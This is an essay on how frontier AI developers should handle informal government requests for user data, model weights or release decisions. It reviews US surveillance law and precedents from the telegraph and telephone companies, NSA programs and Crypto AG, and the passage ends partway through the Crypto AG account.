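# How frontier AI developers should handle informal national security requests

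## What an informal request is, and the law behind it

In an informal request, a government official asks a company for help without using a legal power to compel it, such as a warrant or a court order. The request may come in a phone call, a meeting, a friendly email, or a letter on agency paper that cites no such power. American telegraph, telephone and internet companies have all received informal requests from police and intelligence agencies, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now receive them too. These requests can concern user data, the models themselves, or the timing of releases and research.

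How the law treats an informal request depends heavily on what is requested. Suppose an official at an intelligence agency phones the head of security at an AI lab one evening. If the official asks how good the newest model is at finding software flaws, the security chief can answer or decline, as with any other caller. If the official asks for a particular user's chat history, federal law probably bars the lab from handing it over, however good the reason. But if the official adds that this user has been describing a plan to shoot people that night, the lab may release the relevant messages at once, though it does not have to. If the official instead asks the lab to hold back next month's release, or to send a copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run and alter it), no customer-privacy law prevents the lab from agreeing, and its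 executives could do so by the next morning.

The force behind the request matters too. Approaches from an agency fall roughly into four kinds, from weakest to strongest:

- A plain question. The official asks, and has nothing behind the request except the office.
- A request with a stated legal basis. The official points to a law that permits the company to help, or supplies a document that makes helping lawful. The company may still say no.
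- A request backed by an implied threat. The official, or someone the official speaks for, can hurt the company through a contract, a license or an investigation, and lets that show.
- Compelled process. The company receives a warrant, court order, subpoena or statutory directive, and must obey it or challenge it.

A request is informal if the law does not compel the company to comply, even when the pressure is severe. Official wording is a poor guide to whether a request is binding. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider must preserve evidence for 90 days at an agency's "request", and for 90 more if the agency renews it. The Commerce Department sends exporters "is informed" letters, which the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls an informal tool, although they impose license requirements. Formal-looking requests can also be voluntary. In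 *Testimony of Michael J. Woods*, Woods, who had worked with such demands at the FBI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that through the 1970s agents who needed bank or telephone records "simply asked for them", sometimes in a formal letter that cited national security. A bank manager could easily have taken one of those letters for an order. Whether a request is binding depends on the legal consequence of refusing it, which a company's lawyers can usually find out by asking the agency which statute it relies on.

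### Stored messages and customer records

For most of the twentieth century, little stopped a company from agreeing to an informal request for customer records. In 1976 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* that a bank customer had no standing to contest the disclosure of his bank records. *Senate Report 99-541* (1986) applied this reasoning to computer files, warning that the Constitution might not protect data controlled by a third-party operator, and that the operator could do little to resist unauthorized access. Congress responded that year with the Stored Communications Act.

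The Act's central rule, section 2702, appears in the U.S. Code as *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*. It binds companies that offer the public a service for sending messages or for storing and processing customers' data. Whether a chatbot fits either description is unsettled. These companies may not knowingly divulge the contents of stored communications to anybody, or other customer records, such as names and login times, to a "governmental entity". They may give those other records to anyone else, so a company may sell a data broker records that it may not give the FBI. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* limits "governmental entity" to federal, state and local bodies in the United States, so the ban on disclosing records does not cover a foreign ministry. The ban on disclosing contents does, unless the foreign government has an order under a special executive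 agreement with Washington.

There are exceptions, but none for national security as such. A provider may disclose with the customer's consent, or when it must do so to protect its own rights or property, which would cover a lab reporting an attack on its systems. It may also give police the contents of messages that it came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime.

Agencies in a hurry invoke the emergency exception. It applies if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the emergency requires releasing the data at once. The belief must be the provider's own, and an official's word is only evidence for it. The danger must be physical, so espionage or theft of secrets doesn't qualify unless someone may get hurt. The provider may release only material that relates to the emergency. Release is voluntary, so a company that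 doubts the story can insist on a warrant. Nobody has to tell the customer, but the Attorney General must report to Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received data from in this way, and the basis for the disclosures in cases that closed without charges.

Outside the exceptions, the agency needs legal process, and more sensitive data requires stronger process. A subpoena is enough for basic account details: name, address, session times, network address and means of payment. For other records, excluding contents, the agency needs a warrant or a court order based on specific facts that show the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. It needs a warrant for contents up to 180 days old. Under the text of the Act, agencies can get older contents with a subpoena or court order plus notice to the customer. But in 2010 a federal appeals court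 held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and the large providers have since insisted on one.

A company that complies with a request it should have refused can be sued. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action* (2019), anyone aggrieved by a knowing or intentional violation of the Stored Communications Act can recover actual damages plus the violator's profits, with a minimum of $1,000 per person, as well as legal fees and, if the violation was willful, punitive damages. The plaintiff has two years from when they discovered the disclosure or had a reasonable chance to, so if the cooperation was secret, the two years may not start until a leak. If the minimum applied to every user, disclosing the records of 100,000 people would mean $100 million in damages. But the Fourth, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits require a plaintiff to show some actual damage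 before the minimum applies, according to Internet Cases' *Can a party recover statutory damages under the Stored Communications Act*, and people who lose privacy often have no financial loss to show.

The treatise chapter *Civil Violations (Section 2707)* explains, from cases against America Online and Verizon, that a provider that hands over data on purpose has disclosed it knowingly even if it thought this was lawful, and that courts have refused to make plaintiffs prove bad faith as well. The Act gives the provider a complete defense if it relied in good faith on a warrant or court order, a grand jury subpoena, a legislative or statutory authorization, or one of a few other listed grounds. An officer's assurance that a request is lawful is not one of them, apart from one special kind of emergency wiretap request. Section 2703 also bars lawsuits against providers for obeying valid process.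 A company therefore faces no liability under the Act for refusing an informal request for customer data, but it can face substantial liability for granting one.

### Live interception and intelligence demands

The older Wiretap Act governs communications in transit. Under section 2511 of the U.S. Code (2021), intercepting them without authority is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Under the Code's civil remedy, a victim can also sue for actual damages and the violator's profits or for a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is the greater of $10,000 and $100 for each day of violation. The $10,000 minimum is ten times the minimum for stored data.

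One provision of the Wiretap Act lets a communications provider supply information, facilities or technical help for surveillance without a court order. The provider must first receive a written certification from the Attorney General, or from one of a limited class of officers, that the law requires no warrant or court order, that the government has met all statutory requirements, and that it requires the specified assistance. The certification must state what help the government wants and for how long. Since 2008, a certification for foreign intelligence that rests on a statute must also name the provision. The provider is immune from suit for helping within those terms, but it has a duty of secrecy and is liable for damages if it breaches that duty.

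This is the clearest example of a request with a stated legal basis. The statute authorizes the company to help and does not itself penalize a refusal. The certification puts a senior, identifiable person's view of the law in writing and shifts most of the legal risk to the government. Without it, the company relies on an official's unrecorded view at its own financial risk. If a company asks for the certificate and gets an evasive reply, the government may be unwilling to vouch for the request's legality. The same section makes the criminal surveillance statutes and FISA, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the "exclusive means" for electronic surveillance as FISA defines it and for intercepting domestic communications, which leaves little room for an agency to claim a third, unwritten authority.

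National security letters began as a way to formalize requests that FBI agents had been making informally. In Woods's account, they were ad hoc responses to the privacy laws Congress was passing, meant to let the FBI's national security staff carry on as before. The Congressional Research Service (2015) compares them to administrative subpoenas, issued without a judge's prior approval. Letters to communications companies fall under section 2709 of the U.S. Code, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, under which a provider that receives one "shall comply".

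On paper, the limits on national security letters are fairly tight. Only the FBI director or a designated senior official, down to the head of a field office, may sign one. The letter must name a specific person, entity, phone number or account, a condition Congress added in 2015. The signer must certify that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation into international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities, and an investigation of an American cannot rest solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. The certification provisions cover name, address, length of service and toll billing records, but not the content of messages. If an FBI agent presents a national security letter for a user's conversations, the request for the conversations is therefore informal, and the Stored Communications Act forbids the company to grant it unless an exception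 applies.

National security letters usually come with a gag order, a legal ban on revealing that the demand exists. The gag binds only if the FBI certifies that disclosure may cause one of several listed harms and tells the recipient of the right to court review. The recipient may always talk to a lawyer. If it objects to the gag, it need only notify the government, which then has 30 days under the U.S. Code to ask a court for an order keeping the demand secret. An informal request carries no such gag. An official may ask for discretion, and a company may promise it, but the national security letter statute does not impose secrecy on a company that has received no letter. Separate rules on classified information apply to people who hold clearances.

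Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, works on a larger scale. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence approve surveillance of foreigners abroad for up to a year at a time. The secret FISA court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling the results, but does not approve individual targets. The government then issues directives to US communications providers, who must help. It pays them for this help, and they are immune from lawsuits over it. A provider can ask the FISA court to set a directive aside. All of this is compelled process, even if a company first hears about it in a friendly conversation.

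### What these laws leave out

Every statute above protects a customer from a company that holds the customer's information. The U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2024) defines the "contents" of a communication as information about its substance, purport or meaning, and a communication as a transfer of signs, sounds, images or data. Model weights stored on a lab's servers are not anyone's message, and neither is a decision to loosen the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks, postpone a launch, or keep a research result quiet.

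No comparable law protects these things. If an agency asks for them without any legal power, the company is mostly free to agree, because it owns them. Still, contracts with customers and investors may restrict what it can do, breaking public promises about how a model behaves can lead to deception claims, and export controls may forbid sending weights to a foreign government. But there is no list of permitted exceptions, no $1,000 minimum for damages, no annual count for Congress, and no injured subscriber with an obvious right to sue.

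Under the statute, a lab needs a legal reason to give an agency one user's login times but not to give it the whole model, where the only rules are the company's own. This is strange, but I would not read it as a judgment by Congress that model weights matter less than phone records. The core of the law dates from 1986, when what needed protecting at a computer company was other people's correspondence.

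### Persuasion and coercion

The Constitution puts some limit on informal requests. Jawboning is the common name for officials pressing private companies without using a formal power. The Supreme Court has set out the law on it mainly in two cases, *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) and *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024).

In *Bantam Books* a Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent a book wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices listing publications it found objectionable. The notices thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation, and one added that cooperation would remove the need to recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterwards to check what Silverstein had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed publications and collected the unsold copies. The commission had no power to punish him, and Rhode Island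 argued that he was free to ignore it. The Court accepted that refusing would have broken no law but found that his compliance was not voluntary: "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It left room for officials to consult privately with someone if they genuinely mean to help that person comply with a valid law.

Maria Vullo, the defendant in *Vullo*, had far more power because she ran New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that her department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed. All nine justices held that the NRA had a valid First Amendment claim if this was true. A plaintiff has to allege conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey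 a threat of adverse government action" in order to punish or suppress speech. Both threats and offers of leniency can meet this test. Courts look at the official's authority, the words used, and how the recipient reacted. Officials may still criticize, argue and urge.

The difference matters to AI developers because agencies that make voluntary requests of them often hold power over them. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of new models, and within ten days the Commerce Department had used export controls against one developer. This led HSF Kramer to question how voluntary the review was. But the second part of the *Vullo* test, which concerns speech, fits poorly with much of what an agency might want from a lab. Pressure to withdraw a research paper is pressure on speech. It is much less clear that releasing a model is speech, and a threat made to obtain weights or user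 logs may not suppress anyone's expression.

Even the clear part of the law is hard to enforce because the party under pressure seldom sues. In 1963 the justices noted that a distributor who loses a few titles has too little at stake to go to court, so they let the publishers sue instead. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought a substantial firm with good lawyers could refuse and wait to be prosecuted. Frontier developers fit that description, but so did Lloyd's, which made a deal.

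Third parties harmed by informal requests have trouble proving it in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pushing platforms to delete posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing, because the platforms had their own moderation policies and motives, and the plaintiffs could not tie particular deletions to particular officials or show that they were likely to be harmed again. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*, written before the ruling, had pointed to the contrast with the NRA, whose former insurers were still refusing its business. Someone harmed by a lab's quiet agreement with an agency would be closer to the *Murthy* plaintiffs than to the NRA, and would first have to learn that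 the agreement existed.

Winning such a case also takes years. Vullo met the Lloyd's executives in February 2018, and the Supreme Court's decision six years later only allowed the case to continue. In 2025 the appeals court ended the damages claim against her because of qualified immunity, which protects officials if the law was not clearly established when they acted.

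## Telegraph and telephone companies and the NSA, 1945 to 2012

During the Second World War, censorship law gave US military censors access to all international telegrams, and the censors passed useful foreign ones to military intelligence. That access would end with the war, so in August 1945 two men from the Army Signal Security Agency went to New York to ask the telegraph companies to continue it voluntarily. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church, pieced these visits together thirty years later and described them in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

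An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A vice president of Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the copying illegal. On August 21 the two men went back to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his firm would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president then agreed, provided the Attorney General did not find the plan illegal. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General before giving final approval.

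Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a telegram to divulge its contents, and the companies' lawyers all advised against taking part in the plan. The chief lawyers of the Army and the Navy had approved it, but the executives doubted that military opinions would protect them in a civil court. They also feared the telegraph workers' union, which often reported minor breaches of the rules and could do far more damage by reporting a major one.

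The copying began anyway, with ITT and Western Union taking part by September 1 and RCA by October 9. The committee found no document showing that Attorney General Tom Clark had given the assurance all three had asked for. In a letter of March 1946, the Army conceded that Western Union and RCA were in "precarious positions" because nobody had established that the operation was legal. The Army also wrote that only two or three people in each company knew about it.

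By 1947 the companies were asking for further assurances from the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the President that their help was essential to the national interest and that they would not face prosecution. On December 16 Defense Secretary James Forrestal met representatives of ITT and RCA in Washington and, speaking for President Truman, gave them those assurances. According to the statement Senator Church read for the Church Committee (1975), Forrestal also promised that there would be no public exposure. But he could speak only for the administration then in office, and he warned them that he could not bind his successors.

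In June 1948 Forrestal's office asked Congress to relax section 605 so that agencies chosen by the President could obtain foreign governments' messages. The change would have legalized the program as the Army first conceived it. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session but let its chairman decide whether to send it to the floor. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want the matter discussed on the floor, and the bill went no further. In 1949 the companies asked Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, for fresh assurances, and he told them that Truman and Clark approved. The Church Committee found no sign that any company ever asked again.

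### Why nobody renewed the assurances

Clark left the Justice Department in 1949 and Truman left the White House in January 1953. After that, nobody in office had promised the companies anything, but the copying continued for another 22 years. The National Security Agency (NSA) took over the program, codenamed SHAMROCK, when Truman created the agency in 1952. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, testified that as far as he knew no president after Truman had heard of the program.

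The secrecy that protected the arrangement also kept anyone from reviewing it. The companies decided at the start to keep no documents. The few executives who knew about it retired, and the mid-level managers who took over the routine assumed the arrangement had been valid when it was made. No company witness could recall a review by senior management. One NSA manager ran SHAMROCK from 1952 to 1970 and had two meetings with company officials in those years, both perfunctory.

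In February 1968 a vice president of Western Union International found a microfilm machine in its transmission room. The company's president told his staff to find out who owned it and on what basis it was there. The courier who collected the film told them only that he worked for the Defense Department, and could not explain the arrangement. The company went on supplying some traffic until 1972, when officials "discovered" the arrangement again and stopped it.

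In the early years, NSA staff sorted paper tapes of the telegrams by hand and looked for foreign governments' messages, which they could recognize by codes in the headings. After RCA and ITT moved to magnetic tape in the 1960s, the agency could search everything by computer, including for the names on its watch lists, which came to include Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. L. Britt Snider, the committee's counsel on the case, puts the number of US citizens listed in 1973 at 600 in *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*. The NSA never told the companies that its searches had changed, and the companies never asked what it was doing with their customers' messages.

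In the last two or three years of SHAMROCK, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The Church Committee called the program probably the largest government interception program affecting Americans ever undertaken. The companies took no payment, and all said they had acted out of patriotism. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the program in May 1975. According to the NSA, it had stopped producing much of value and the risk of exposure had grown.

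### Exposure, and the law of 1978

Snider had recommended leaving the companies' names out of the committee's report, since they had acted from patriotic motives and publicity could bring lawsuits and scare off other firms. The chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, answered that they had owed their customers privacy and deserved exposure. President Ford telephoned members of the committee, and Attorney General Edward Levi came in person to ask them not to publish. A majority voted to publish, and on November 6, 1975, Church read the names into the record.

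Forrestal's promise of no exposure failed, as he had warned it might. Executives from all three companies faced a hostile House hearing, and customers sued within weeks. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody. The companies had trouble proving what officials had told them because they could produce no records. The papers on the 1945 visits and Forrestal's meeting turned up in government files only in March and April 1976, after the investigation had closed. Snider found the timing highly suspicious. He also doubted the companies' claim to have no papers of their own, since the matter had occupied their top managers for at least four years.

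Congress responded in 1978 with FISA, which created the secret court and protected carriers from civil suits when they obeyed the court's orders. In Snider's experience, company lawyers became more involved after SHAMROCK, and the responsible officials signed written agreements.

### The letters of 2001 to 2006

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government bypassed the FISA court. A classified draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), leaked in 2013, gives the best account of how the government enlisted the phone companies. The NSA considered the court too slow, since an ordinary application took four to six weeks to produce data and an emergency one took a day or more. On October 4, President George W. Bush authorized the agency to collect two kinds of data without court orders: phone calls and emails linked to terrorism or Afghanistan, if one party might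 be abroad, and records of who had contacted whom. The authorization ran for 30 days, and he kept renewing it until January 2007.

Between the attacks and the authorization, two carriers contacted the NSA without being asked and offered to help. One offered call records, but the NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested that the company try the FBI.

On October 8, a public holiday, the NSA called in the staff who managed its relations with three carriers and told them to seek the companies' cooperation. Over the next few business days, the staff met separately with security-cleared officials at each company, and all three companies agreed. Together they had access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States. The NSA told the companies that participation was voluntary and did not officially tell any of them what the others had decided. In 1945, by contrast,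 the Army had used the other companies' cooperation to persuade ITT.

The carriers began work once the NSA confirmed that letters were on the way. The NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, signed the first letters, which went out on October 16. He asked for international traffic, bulk call records and internet data. He wrote that the President had authorized the help under his constitutional powers, with the legal concurrence of the Attorney General. Hayden or his deputy wrote again at each renewal. By December 2006 the agency had sent 147 letters to five companies.

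The inspector general's staff identified the companies only by letter:

| Company | Approached | What it asked for | What happened | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | October 2001, after offering help | No request recorded | Supplied calls, emails and records until 2007 | 44 |
| B | October 2001, after offering help | No request recorded | Supplied calls, emails and records until 2007 | 44 |
| C | October 2001 | A written opinion from the Attorney General and a directive to comply | Got a letter with both in August 2003; supplied calls throughout | 46 |
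| D | September 2002 | No request recorded | Supplied a little email in 2003, then stopped | 11 |
| E | Early 2002 | No request recorded | Chief executive agreed; general counsel later decided against | 2 |
| F | October 2002 | A letter from the Attorney General certifying legality | Chief executive reportedly agreed; never took part, over liability | 0 |
| G | April 2003 | Time to consult outside lawyers | NSA dropped the approach | 0 |

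At companies E and F, the chief executive agreed to take part, but the lawyers' concerns prevailed. Company G wanted only a second legal opinion, but the NSA decided that the firm's help was not worth the risk of telling more outsiders about the program. Of the companies that took part, Company C handled the request best. In June 2003, concerned about its potential liability, it asked for a letter signed by the Attorney General himself, and it had one by August. But by then it had been handing over calls for nearly two years, and the letter relied on the President's constitutional powers and cited no statute.

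The letters reflected less legal judgment than they appeared to. NSA lawyers drafted them, but the assurance in them depended on Justice Department opinions that the White House would not let those lawyers read. When the NSA's general counsel asked to see the original opinion, the Vice President's counsel refused and read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line. The agency's inspector general thought it "odd" to keep the legal reasoning from the people carrying out the program. Yet the Attorney General's approval was meant to reassure the companies. Offices of Inspectors General (2009), a joint review by several agencies' watchdogs, reports that former Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said it was important for the cooperating firms to know about the approval.

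In March 2004 the Attorney General's approval briefly lapsed. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that federal law prohibited the bulk collection of internet records, and the White House counsel signed the renewal in place of the Attorney General. The NSA informed the companies of this in letters dated March 12. A careful general counsel could have noticed the change and asked why the Attorney General had not signed. Companies A, B and C continued to supply calls. A week later the President withdrew the authority to collect the internet records and gave the NSA another week to stop.

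The *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. On January 24, 2006, the Attorney General sent companies A, B and C a certification that "no warrant or court order was or is required by law". The Wiretap Act had provided for such certifications throughout the program. The past tense was meant to cover the more than four years of help that the companies had given without one.

After the *Times* story, one provider also said that it would rather hand over call records under a court order than at the President's request. The Justice Department went to the FISA court, which issued an order in May 2006, and collection continued without a break. Court orders did reduce the collection of message content. When that part of the program moved to the court in January 2007, the number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under collection fell from 11,000 to 3,000, and Congress soon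 replaced the order with broader powers. A company that insists on legal process can therefore slow an agency down, sometimes badly. But in this case the delay led the government to ask Congress for the powers it wanted, an approach Forrestal had given up on in 1948.

### Qwest

In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA had been collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans from AT&T, BellSouth and Verizon. Qwest, which ran local phone service across much of the western United States, became known for refusing to take part. The paper said Qwest's lawyers had asked the NSA to go to the FISA court or get a letter from the Attorney General's office, and the agency would do neither. Herbert Stern, the lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive Joseph Nacchio, confirmed the refusal the next day. He said Nacchio had asked whether there was a warrant or other legal process, learned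 there was none, and concluded that handing over the records would break telecommunications privacy law.

Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest. In court filings unsealed in October 2007, his lawyers said that at a meeting at the agency's headquarters on February 27, 2001, he had turned down a request he believed was illegal, and that the agency had then shut Qwest out of contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The filings as released do not show what the request was.

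Some evidence supports this. *USA Today*'s sources said the NSA had warned Qwest that continuing to refuse might hurt its chances of winning classified work. But no public document shows the agency withholding a contract because of a refusal, and companies also lose large contracts to rival bidders for ordinary reasons. The meeting also took place more than six months before the September attacks, so whatever Nacchio turned down then was not part of the program Bush authorized in October.

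Nacchio also had a strong motive to make the claim. In April 2007 a jury had convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading for selling about $52 million of Qwest stock in the spring of 2001, when he knew the company was likely to miss its public financial targets. He said he had expected secret government contracts to make up the difference. The jury did not hear the classified evidence for that, so its verdict does not settle what happened at the NSA. An appeals panel overturned the conviction in 2008 on other grounds, but the full court restored it in 2009, and he went to prison.

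According to the inspector general's draft, Company E received its request in early 2002, for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Qwest is the obvious candidate because it was Utah's main phone company and sponsored the Games, but the draft doesn't confirm this. If E was Qwest, then the NSA recorded that its chief executive, who was still Nacchio, agreed to cooperate in February 2002, and it was the general counsel who eventually said no. The claim of retaliation is plausible but unproven. The evidence for the refusal itself is much stronger, and refusing kept Qwest out of the $200 billion lawsuit that customers brought against AT&T, BellSouth and Verizon within days of the *USA Today* story.

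Senator Patrick Leahy, then the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, asked why the government had let some companies refuse if the program was legal and necessary. Executives could have asked the NSA the same question in 2001, since an agency that can compel help seldom needs to ask companies to volunteer it.

### A technician and forty lawsuits

The telegraph executives of 1945 worried that their own workers would expose them. At AT&T, a retired technician, Mark Klein, did expose the company. He had worked in its building at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco, and in January 2006 he took company documents to the nearby offices of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026) retells the visit from a book by Cindy Cohn, then EFF's legal director.

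Klein had looked after the seventh-floor room where AT&T's fiber-optic backbone met the wider internet. In his statement, reposted by CorpWatch as *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, he described a cabinet on those circuits that split the light in each fiber. One copy of the traffic continued on its way, and the other went down by cable to a "secret room" on the sixth floor, Room 641A. Only employees cleared by the NSA could enter the room.

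Klein had no clearance and could not see what happened to the data inside the room. For that, EFF relied on J. Scott Marcus, a former technology adviser at the Federal Communications Commission. EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* summarizes both men's testimony and describes the equipment in the room as well suited to capturing and analyzing large volumes of communications. The testimony is good evidence that AT&T copied its customers' traffic wholesale for the NSA, but weaker evidence of how much the agency kept or read. It also suggests that such cooperation is hard to hide from staff, since technicians had to install the equipment and the people who maintained the lines could see where the cables went.

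EFF filed *Hepting v. AT&T* that month, the first lawsuit against a carrier over the program. By October 2007, more than forty suits had reached one federal court in San Francisco, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). Together they sought hundreds of billions of dollars. Several state utility commissions had also opened investigations, and the federal government was suing officials in five states to stop those investigations.

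The damages claims were so large because the privacy laws set minimum damages per person. For 20 million customers, the $1,000 minimum in the Stored Communications Act comes to $20 billion, and the $10,000 minimum in the Wiretap Act to $200 billion. No court awarded anything like that, and the plaintiffs would have had to prove whose messages the companies had handed over. Still, even a small chance of losing is a serious risk for a company facing claims of that size.

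The companies could not defend themselves properly because of the government they had helped. The Justice Department claimed that whether any carrier had cooperated was a state secret. This kept carriers in court, because one with a valid court order or certification could not show it to the judge, and one that had done nothing could not prove it.

The same secrecy limited the companies' public statements. AT&T would neither confirm nor deny anything. Verizon (2006) said that none of its businesses had given the NSA call records between the September 11 attacks and January 2006, when it bought the long-distance carrier MCI. Asked about MCI, a spokesman said that the statement was about Verizon. Customers could not tell what that left out. Seven years later, a leaked FISA court order showed that the former MCI business was by then legally required to give the NSA its call records every day.

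### How Congress ended the suits

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the letters sent to the companies and concluded in October 2007 that the carriers had acted in good faith. Every letter cited the President's authorization, and all but the March 2004 letter also cited the Attorney General's finding that the program was lawful. The committee also took into account that officials expected more attacks in the months after September 11. It feared that if the lawsuits continued, companies would refuse even lawful requests or insist on going to court each time. It took no position on whether the program had been legal.

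The same report contains the strongest objection to the immunity. The committee acknowledged that private companies have an "unparalleled ability" to demand the proper legal papers, because the government has to go through them to reach people's communications. Excusing the companies that did not demand those papers weakens that check. The committee responded by limiting the immunity to one program over one period. It did not know, or could not say in public, how many firms had resisted the same request at the time. Companies E and F never took part, so the carriers that agreed had a real choice, although the government was asking them to trust the Attorney General in an emergency.

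Congress passed the immunity in July 2008, in the same act that created Section 702 of FISA. The provision, now 50 U.S.C. § 1885a, required a court to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that the company had helped between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007, in response to a written request from a top official that described the program as authorized by the President and determined to be lawful. A judge could reject the certification only if substantial evidence did not support it. The Attorney General could also certify in secret that a company had done nothing, or had acted under a court order or statutory directive. Firms could then have suits dismissed even when state secrecy kept them from presenting a defense.

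Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed the certifications at once, and in 2009 the trial court dismissed the claims against the carriers, according to ZwillGen's *Telecoms Celebrate New Year with End to TSP Lawsuits*. The customers appealed, arguing that the power to end lawsuits belonged to Congress and the courts, but Congress had given it to the executive. On December 29, 2011, the Ninth Circuit upheld the law, finding that it violated neither the separation of powers nor due process, according to Justia's *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al* (2011). The court reasoned in part that customers could still sue the government, as EFF noted. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012, ending it. Carolyn Jewel, one of the *Hepting* plaintiffs, had sued the NSA and other officials in 2008. Her case ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been legal.

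The carriers thus paid no damages, but avoiding them took more than six years of litigation and an act of Congress that nobody could have promised them in 2001. The immunity covered only written requests from the Attorney General or the head or deputy head of an intelligence agency, so a carrier that had relied on a phone call or a meeting would still have had to defend itself in court. The telegraph companies had relied on spoken assurances from officials who left office within a few years, and by 1975 the companies could not document those assurances.

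Other companies cannot count on the same immunity. The committee called it a "one-time response to an unparalleled national experience" and wrote that it greatly preferred companies to insist on the existing statutory forms. Section 1885a protects companies that do so in the future. A company that hands over its customers' messages today based on a letter like Hayden's, with no statute behind it, would have to persuade Congress to grant immunity again.

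## Secret changes to products: Crypto AG and RSA

The telegraph and telephone companies copied their customers' messages but did not weaken the service. Other companies went further and sold security products that an intelligence agency had made easier to break. These cases are the closest precedent for a request that an AI developer secretly change how a model behaves, because buyers can seldom see how a cipher machine or a chatbot works inside.

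The best-documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained a classified CIA history of the operation, finished in 2004, and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Miller (2020) told the story for the Post in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, and the Daily Herald ran the same account as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine, but both histories come from the agencies that ran the operation and describe it as a triumph.

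### A gentlemen's understanding

Boris Hagelin, Crypto's founder, made his fortune in the Second World War, when the US Army ordered about 140,000 of his portable M-209 cipher machines. In the early 1950s he developed a stronger machine, the CX-52, which briefly stumped American codebreakers. The United States had no legal power over a Swedish businessman with a factory in Switzerland, but it had leverage. Hagelin felt loyal to the country and hoped to keep it as a customer, and the Americans could ruin his market by selling their surplus M-209s. He had also been friends since the 1930s with William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker.

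The CIA history dates the first deal to a dinner the two men had at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1951. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and everyone else would get older, weaker ones. In return, he would receive up to $700,000 to make up for lost sales. Hagelin kept his side of the deal from the start, although American officials argued over the terms for years and were slow to keep theirs.

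Friedman's papers show that in February 1955 he took a proposal to Hagelin in Zug, and Hagelin accepted it without delay. The National Security Archive (2020), a nonprofit that publishes declassified documents, describes this as probably the first agreement to limit the strength of the machines that certain customers bought. The method seems to have been to give customers with the same machine different instruction manuals, some of which led them to use it less securely. By 1957 the two men were discussing three levels of security, one for countries friendly to the West, one for friendly neutrals such as Finland, and one for countries "of doubtful orientation", among them India, Indonesia and Egypt. Secret printed marks would distinguish the manuals.

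By then Hagelin was unhappy with the arrangement. The German company Siemens was selling to countries where the understanding restricted his own sales, and the Americans had turned down his request to sell some old M-209s to Argentina. He considered selling the firm to Siemens, but in 1960 he instead signed a "licensing agreement" with the CIA that paid him $855,000, plus a $70,000 annual retainer and cash for marketing. He was now financially dependent on the agency, nine years after agreeing to the favor over dinner.

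### Rigged machines

American officials had long wondered whether Hagelin would let them tamper with his machines. Friedman stopped them from asking because he thought Hagelin would think this went too far. This changed in the 1960s, when Hagelin needed outside help to design electronic circuits. An electronic cipher machine hides a message by mixing it with a long stream of random-looking characters, and anyone who can predict the stream can recover the message. Peter Jenks, an analyst at the NSA, realized that a clever designer could build a circuit whose stream looked endless but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The NSA designed all the inner workings of the H-460, which Crypto launched in 1967.

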